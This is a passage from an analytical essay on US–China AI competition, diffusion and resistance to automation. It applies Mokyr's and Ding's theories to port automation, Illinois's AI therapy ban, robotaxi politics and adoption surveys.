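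Competition inside each country may offset some of this. Gul counts only three American companies at the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), but dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came from Tsinghua University. China could therefore stay close to the frontier even if one or two of its best companies failed.

Chinese cities compete as well. Local governments provided two-thirds of the country's science and technology funding in 2022, according to Williams, and Hefei alone manages twelve government-backed venture funds. This looks unlike the closed empire that Mokyr used as an example of stagnation. But because cities are not independent states, nobody can escape the central government's authority by moving from Hefei to Shenzhen. Falling property revenue also threatens the cities' ability to keep funding technology.

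Williams describes China's approach to incumbents as a "bird cage" model, a term from the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei, in which the state supports new industries and sidelines older, low-tech ones. Some older industries invest in the new ones. Moutai, a state-owned liquor maker, has set up funds for semiconductors and biotechnology, which gives it a stake in the new techniques, much as Lancashire mill owners gained one by buying steam engines. But the state can also back the wrong technology, and local losers and rivals cannot easily overrule it.

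Mokyr is wary of relying on rivalry between nations. In his December 2025 Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2025), he credits it with advancing science and cites the American response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. But he calls political fragmentation a "knife-edge problem" because it can also lead to disasters such as the war that broke out in August 1914. By Mokyr's count, Europe had only 60 to 70 years without a major conflict between 1500 and 2000. Taylor's theory of creative insecurity has the same problem, since the threat that leads a government to support innovation may turn into a war.

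### Mokyr's worries about institutions

Mokyr's lecture is about whether technological progress can continue, not about which country will lead it. He is optimistic about the technology, since better instruments lead to better science, which leads to new techniques. His doubts are about institutions, and several of these doubts apply directly to the United States or China.

Immigration is the clearest American case. Mokyr argues that the United States attracted the world's best scientists because it was open to foreigners and its universities and laboratories competed for them. He says scientists will go elsewhere if immigration policies make a country less hospitable. The risk of losing them restrains a government only if it cares about keeping them. Mokyr also fears that populists will turn against scientists while attacking elites.

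The obvious concern for China is autocracy. Mokyr lists Xi among the rulers whose regimes are hostile to free research and a free market for ideas. China's recent models are some evidence against this concern, because its engineers have stayed within months of the frontier under Xi. Mokyr could reply that following is easier than leading. Williams reports that Xi has acknowledged weaknesses in China's "original innovation capabilities". China would have to keep producing new methods of its own to show that autocracy is no great handicap.

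Economic nationalism affects both countries. Mokyr counts sanctions, tariffs and support for "strategic industries" among the policies that may seriously slow progress. Export controls on chips probably help the United States keep its lead for now, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips, which could make the lead harder to keep later.

In an interview that Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* published in November 2026, Mokyr said that AI's "power centers" worried him and that the investment looked like a speculative bubble. According to the Review's summary, he thinks the right response is still to move faster, because climate change and ageing populations are urgent problems, but he also worries about contestability, the ability of newcomers to challenge dominant firms. The American frontier is contestable in one respect, since no single company leads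 every ranking. It is less certain that a fourth company could still join the leaders, given what frontier models cost to train.

### Whether use matters more than invention

The gap between frontier models matters less under Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion, the spread of a technique through an economy after its invention. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that many industries can use. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), he argues that spreading such technologies widely does more for a country's economic power than inventing them or dominating the new industry.

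His main example is machine tools between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany were ahead of the United States in science and built very sophisticated tools. But American manufacturers used machine tools across many industries to make standardised, interchangeable parts, and the resulting growth in productivity made the United States the leading economic power.

Ding attributes the difference to skills and connections. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained many, but they concentrated on theory and had weak links to industry. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave the United States land-grant universities in every state, many of which trained engineers, while professional associations spread knowledge between industries. In Ding's explanation, Britain could fall behind because too few people knew how to use new machines, even without the incumbents who block them in Mokyr's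 account.

How quickly AI spreads through each country's firms could matter more than the present gap between the countries. Suppose one country gets a technology six months before another but takes 20 years to bring it into half its firms. If the other country takes 12 years, it reaches that point seven and a half years sooner despite starting later.

In 2022 Ding thought the American and Chinese governments both cared too much about breakthroughs. He warned that only 3% of American firms in a 2018 survey were using AI, and that AI might take four decades to affect national productivity. But he saw American strengths, including many joint papers by universities and companies, and technical standards led by industry. He feared that China's government would set standards too early and lock in outdated technology.

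The 3% figure is now too old to use, and China's strategy has moved closer to Ding's view. JPMorganChase describes China as betting on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems such as robots. Cheap open-weight models may help China do this, but American firms can download them too.

### If AI speeds up AI research

AI may break with past patterns because it can help improve itself. A country whose models speed up its own AI research could pull further ahead, perhaps before the people who stand to lose can organise resistance.

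Suppose that the leader is six months ahead and AI then doubles its pace of research. In one calendar year it makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the follower's pace stays the same, the lead grows from six months' worth of progress to eighteen. But if the follower gets the same research tools six months later and speeds up too, it stays six calendar months behind. The argument therefore requires the leader both to speed up its research and to keep the benefits from spreading.

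The United States and China both already have models that can write efficient code for the specialised chips AI researchers use to run experiments. In July 2026, China's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 were both at the frontier in this skill, which scaling01 notes saves researchers time and money.

Rivals also copy quickly, which is the main objection to the argument. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). scaling01 points out that followers also have an easier task because the leader has already shown which direction works. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the British government's testers found open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity tasks in 2026,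 compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

But public tests may miss the most important part of the lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of how Chinese companies keep up, says OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models in-house than Z.ai and Moonshot. The American companies often take months to release a model, while Z.ai probably takes days. An unreleased model can speed up research at the company that built it, and rivals can't train on its answers.

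Computing power limits how much AI can speed up research. If computer experiments take up half of a project's time and AI makes all the other work instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. More chips would allow more experiments at once, which favours the United States as long as its advantage in computing lasts.

A company may improve its models in weeks, but the wider economy benefits only after institutions such as hospitals, courts and factories change how they work. In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr says that institutions have usually adapted to new technology, but slowly, and warns that faster change makes it less certain they will adapt in time.

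If AI-driven research is already widening the American lead, Chinese companies should be taking longer to match each new American model. No such trend was clear by the end of 2026. The estimated lag fell from about eight months in April to about five in July, before the warning in November that it might reach nine.

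## Judging whether resistance to AI adoption will slow a leading country

Mokyr's theory implies that a leading country is in danger when people who lose from new techniques can block enough of them. Many Americans oppose particular uses of AI, but opposition alone doesn't slow a country down. Four questions help to judge whether a case matters:

1. Who loses from the technique?
2. Can they move the decision out of the market, for example to a legislature or a licensing board?
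3. Did they in fact stop or delay the technique?
4. Can users or developers go elsewhere?

American opponents of automation have recently resisted it outside the market, through a union contract, a licensing law, and pressure on state and city politicians.

### A union contract at the ports

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts stand to lose jobs to semi-automated cranes. The cranes are far from frontier AI, but a union could bargain over AI in the same way. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days, which caused cargo backlogs at 36 ports, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The strikers returned to work after employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, on condition that the two sides reached an agreement on automation by 15 January 2025.

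The Maritime Executive reported that the union had said it would not accept even semi-automation. The union also had the support of Donald Trump, then president-elect. Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract* quotes him writing in December that the money saved by automation was "nowhere near" the harm to American workers.

The two sides reached a compromise on 8 January. An unnamed source told Fortune (2025) that the ports gained more leeway to introduce new technology, but would have to hire new workers when they did so and could not automate fully. The International Longshoremen’s Association (2025) announced on 25 February that nearly 99% of voting members had approved the contract, which runs until 30 September 2030.

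Job guarantees can discourage employers from buying a machine without banning it. Suppose a crane costs a port an extra $1 million a year and replaces ten workers who cost $150,000 each. The port saves $500,000 a year by buying it. If the labor contract also requires the port to hire four other workers at the same cost, the port loses $100,000 a year instead and has no financial reason to buy the crane.

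The contract rules out full automation until 2030 and may slow partial automation, though we can't tell from its terms how many cranes the ports would otherwise have bought. Shipping companies can't avoid it by switching to another large port on the same coast, but crane makers can sell to ports in other countries. The contract could therefore hold back the productivity of American ports without stopping anyone from inventing better cranes.

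### A licensing law for therapy

In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy. Companies there cannot offer or advertise mental health treatment unless a licensed professional conducts it, the Daily Herald reported. According to the National Law Review, licensed professionals may not let AI communicate with clients as a therapist, detect clients' emotions or make treatment decisions independently. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

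Therapists and social workers would clearly lose business to cheap AI therapy, and they had a say in the law. The state's professional regulator, IDFPR (2025), said the law resulted from its collaboration with legislators and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. The law's limits on how professionals use AI resemble guild rules on how members made cloth. Without these limits, one licensed therapist could use hundreds of chatbots to take clients from all the others.

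But the regulator also pointed to a real danger, citing a news report in which a therapy chatbot advised a fictional patient with a history of addiction to take "a small hit of meth". The wish to protect patients and the wish to protect therapists' incomes can lead to the same law, so a professional association's involvement does not prove that self-interest was the only motive.

The law has probably removed some products from the Illinois market. The news aggregator Particle, in *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, reported that the provider Ash Therapy had blocked users in the state until the requirements became clearer. The law's wider effect is doubtful because the regulator relies on complaints, and the Daily Herald suggested that a company might be able to comply just by adding a disclaimer to its website.

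The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, and people in Illinois can still discuss depression with a general-purpose chatbot. Some users may be worse off if the specialised products that withdrew were safer. Developers can still sell therapy products in states without such a law, though Nevada passed a similar one in June 2025.

### State and city decisions on robotaxis

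Taxi and ride-hailing drivers have had the most success against robotaxis where companies needed a change in the law. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed letting companies such as Waymo apply to run driverless cars outside New York City. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, opposed the plan because of the threat to jobs, according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*. Hochul had withdrawn it by 19 February, as Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026) reported. In the city, officials let an eight-car Waymo pilot expire on 31 March, according to Zipper's *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026).

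The Massachusetts governor's office planned to include permission for driverless taxis in an economic development bill, but dropped the provision in the spring of 2026 after meeting labour leaders, including those of the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*).

In Minneapolis, the drivers' supporters needed a new rule, and so far they have failed to enact one. The city council voted to require human safety monitors in robotaxis. The monitors would have earned at least the minimum wage, according to Rogelberg's *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (2026). Paying them would have cancelled much of the saving from not employing a driver. Mayor Jacob Frey called the rules a back-door ban and vetoed them. On 15 October 2026, seven council members voted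 to override the veto, two fewer than needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

Seven votes are a majority of the 13-member council but not two-thirds, so the result depended on the decision rule. In New York and Massachusetts, drivers won if politicians did nothing, while in Minneapolis they needed a majority and then, after the veto, two-thirds. Their supporters have promised to try again. Waymo was still testing there with people behind the wheel and had not begun to carry paying passengers.

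A local ban can last for decades without stopping a technology from spreading elsewhere. Dressel (2026), in *The Jersey Pump Principle*, recalls that New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, partly to protect jobs, and that drivers there still can't fill their own tanks. But self-service pumps spread through the rest of the country. Waymo could likewise expand elsewhere if a city banned its cars. It planned to expand across 20 cities in 2026, including Dallas, Nashville and London.

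New York can delay robotaxis for its own residents without stopping Waymo from improving them elsewhere. Invention would be more likely to slow if most large cities kept robotaxis out, because companies would then expect to earn less from improving them.

### China's drivers and the "AI Plus" plan

Chinese drivers have objected to robotaxis too. In mid-2024 a taxi company in Wuhan petitioned the city's transport authorities to restrict Apollo Go, a driverless taxi service run by the technology company Baidu, arguing that it was taking drivers' work. Baidu kept the service running and later expanded it to Dubai.

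The losers in Wuhan were much the same as in New York, but they had fewer ways to influence the decision. Chinese drivers cannot form independent unions or vote out city officials, and national policy favours adoption. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, aims for more than 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

Resistance could still slow adoption in China. Drivers would not need a vote to slow robotaxis, because officials who fear unrest could decide to do it. A target is also only what a government wants, and firms may act quite differently.

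### When slow adoption has other causes

Most American firms were not using AI when the Census Bureau surveyed them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) analyses the Bureau's detailed survey of late 2025 and early 2026. In the Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that individuals report more use than firms do. The state-run China Internet Network Information Center published a figure for AI use across China's whole population.

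| Who uses AI | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, in any business function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Very large US firms in information, professional services and finance | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 50–60% |
| Individuals in the US, generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | about 41% |
| People in China, generative AI for any purpose | June 2025 | 36.5% |

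The Chinese figure cannot show which country is ahead, because it includes people who use a chatbot only for fun and doesn't cover firms. Surveys of firms are hard to compare even between the United States and Europe. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that the EU survey covers eight specific technologies, while the American one has a single general question, which may miss a substantial share of use.

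*Are Humans the Greatest Bottleneck to AI Progress?* (2025), an essay published by AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, blames low adoption on resistance. It argues that companies' in-house lawyers see only the risks of AI, while middle managers delay or quietly sabotage it to protect their teams and careers.

Census data suggest that lawyers and managers are not the main obstacle to AI adoption, since large companies have the most of both and are more likely to use AI. In August 2026 about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI, compared with more than a third of the largest, according to *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*. But large firms also have more money and more departments in which somebody might try AI, so lawyers and managers could still be limiting how widely it spreads inside them. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business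 functions.

Unlike a law, resistance inside a company can't stop competitors from adopting AI and taking that company's customers. If a manager blocks AI out of mistaken caution, the company should eventually lose money.

Firms have other reasons to move slowly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a "patient" camp in the debate over AI and jobs, which expects unreliable products, invented answers and the difficulty of reorganising work to slow adoption. A lack of skills, which Ding blames for Britain's slow use of machine tools, could have the same effect. Doctors would have been right not to rely on one hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it missed two-thirds of cases (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute).

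Slow change in national economic figures is normal even for a leading country. Britain's economy grew by only 2.3% a year in the strongest years of the Industrial Revolution (Rinehart 2026, *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*).

Comparing places with different rules is a better way to detect resistance. If robotaxis spread through Dallas and Nashville but not New York, New York's laws are a likely reason. If small firms adopt AI slowly in every state, whatever the local rules and unions, cost, skills or reliability is a more likely explanation.

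Resistance may also grow. Bonney and colleagues report that only 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI, and that 66% of users relied on it solely to help people with their tasks. Few people had therefore obviously lost out at the start of 2026. But firms that used AI in more functions, and invested more in it, were more likely to have cut jobs. If AI spreads more deeply through firms, more workers will have a reason to try to stop it.

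### When an objection is justified

Some rules slow a technique because it does harm, and a country is better off with them. One way to tell these from rules that protect incumbents is to check whether a rule prohibits conduct or licenses persons, a test by Mingdong He that Legal Theory Blog presents in *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026). If a rule bans certain conduct, anyone who avoids that conduct may compete, while a licence decides who may compete at all.

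Illinois reserved therapy for licensed people instead of prohibiting chatbots from encouraging drug use or self-harm, so a chatbot that proved safer than the average therapist would still be illegal. That makes the law look more like protection for incumbents. But licences can be reasonable where mistakes are serious and customers can't judge quality, and therapy arguably meets both conditions. Mingdong He accepts licensing for medicines, though not for frontier AI research.

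Robotaxis show the difference more clearly. According to Dressel, California's motor vehicle department ordered Cruise, a rival of Waymo, to take its cars off the road after accidents, citing an "unreasonable risk to public safety". The department acted on how one company's cars had performed, whereas the Minneapolis rules would have required a monitor in every company's cars. Supporters of those rules said the city needed them to protect thousands of jobs. Protecting jobs is a legitimate political aim, but resisting a technology for that reason is the kind of resistance Mokyr's theory describes.

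### Who should set the pace

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that laws written for a particular technology usually do more harm than good. Legislators have to guess how the technology will develop, the rules are hard to update, and organised companies shape them to their own advantage. Dickinson would leave most problems to general laws on fraud, injury and contracts, which courts can apply to AI as they did to earlier inventions. The main drawback is that courts usually act after someone has been hurt.

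Laws already reserve a good deal of work for people. About a fifth of American jobs require formal certification, according to *Human-by-Law*, another AEI article (Rinehart, 2026). Other rules require a person to be present or to make the final decision. American freight trains must have two crew members, although European countries have moved to one. Rhode Island requires grocery shops to staff one checkout for every three self-service ones. Seven states recently passed laws requiring human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement.

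Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a more favourable view of institutions, which they see as a source of stability. They expect the speed at which AI transforms society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in the models, and they think that slowing change can give society valuable time.

But Kapoor and colleagues don't defend every obstacle. They criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. They also want to reform institutions. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, for example, they would ask how to make testing faster. They disagree with Dickinson mainly about the remedy, because they want better institutions and Dickinson wants fewer new rules.

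American adoption figures fit the view of Kapoor and colleagues better than the idea that law is the main obstacle. About four-fifths of firms were not using AI, and if a fifth of jobs require certification, licensing can't explain most of that. The law could still block AI completely in one occupation without changing the national average much, however, and legal limits will matter more as AI becomes able to do work reserved for license holders.

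China's figures can't settle the argument, because they don't separate the effects of law, government pressure and firms' own choices. A useful comparison would track the adoption of the same product, such as a robotaxi or a diagnostic tool, in similar cities in both countries.

### AI companies as future incumbents

Today's challengers may resist the next technology, as printers' guilds did after printers replaced scribes. Uber's arrival threatened taxi drivers in the 2010s, but ride-hailing drivers are now campaigning beside them against robotaxis. Streetsblog reports that the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, backs a ban on robotaxis throughout New York State.

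OpenAI or Google could adopt a better way of training models and profit from it, like the mill owners who bought steam engines. They would have more reason to oppose a method that made huge data centres unnecessary, because much smaller companies could then compete with them.

Regulation could give large technology companies a way to resist. Dickinson expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Expensive rules can also favour large firms. Mingdong He cites evidence that the cost of complying with the EU's data protection law falls as firms get bigger. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout says AI companies have asked for their own regulator, immunity from laws against collusion, and federal preemption, which would override state laws.

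These requests do not yet show that AI companies are blocking a rival technique. Preemption would remove obstacles to AI, which is what a challenger wants. A company that thinks its products are dangerous also has an honest reason to ask for regulation. A licence that only the largest developers could afford would be stronger evidence of blocking, especially if it applied to small models that posed little risk.

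Even then, an American licence could not stop developers in China from working on the cheaper method. The largest American companies might keep their position at home while the United States lost its lead abroad.
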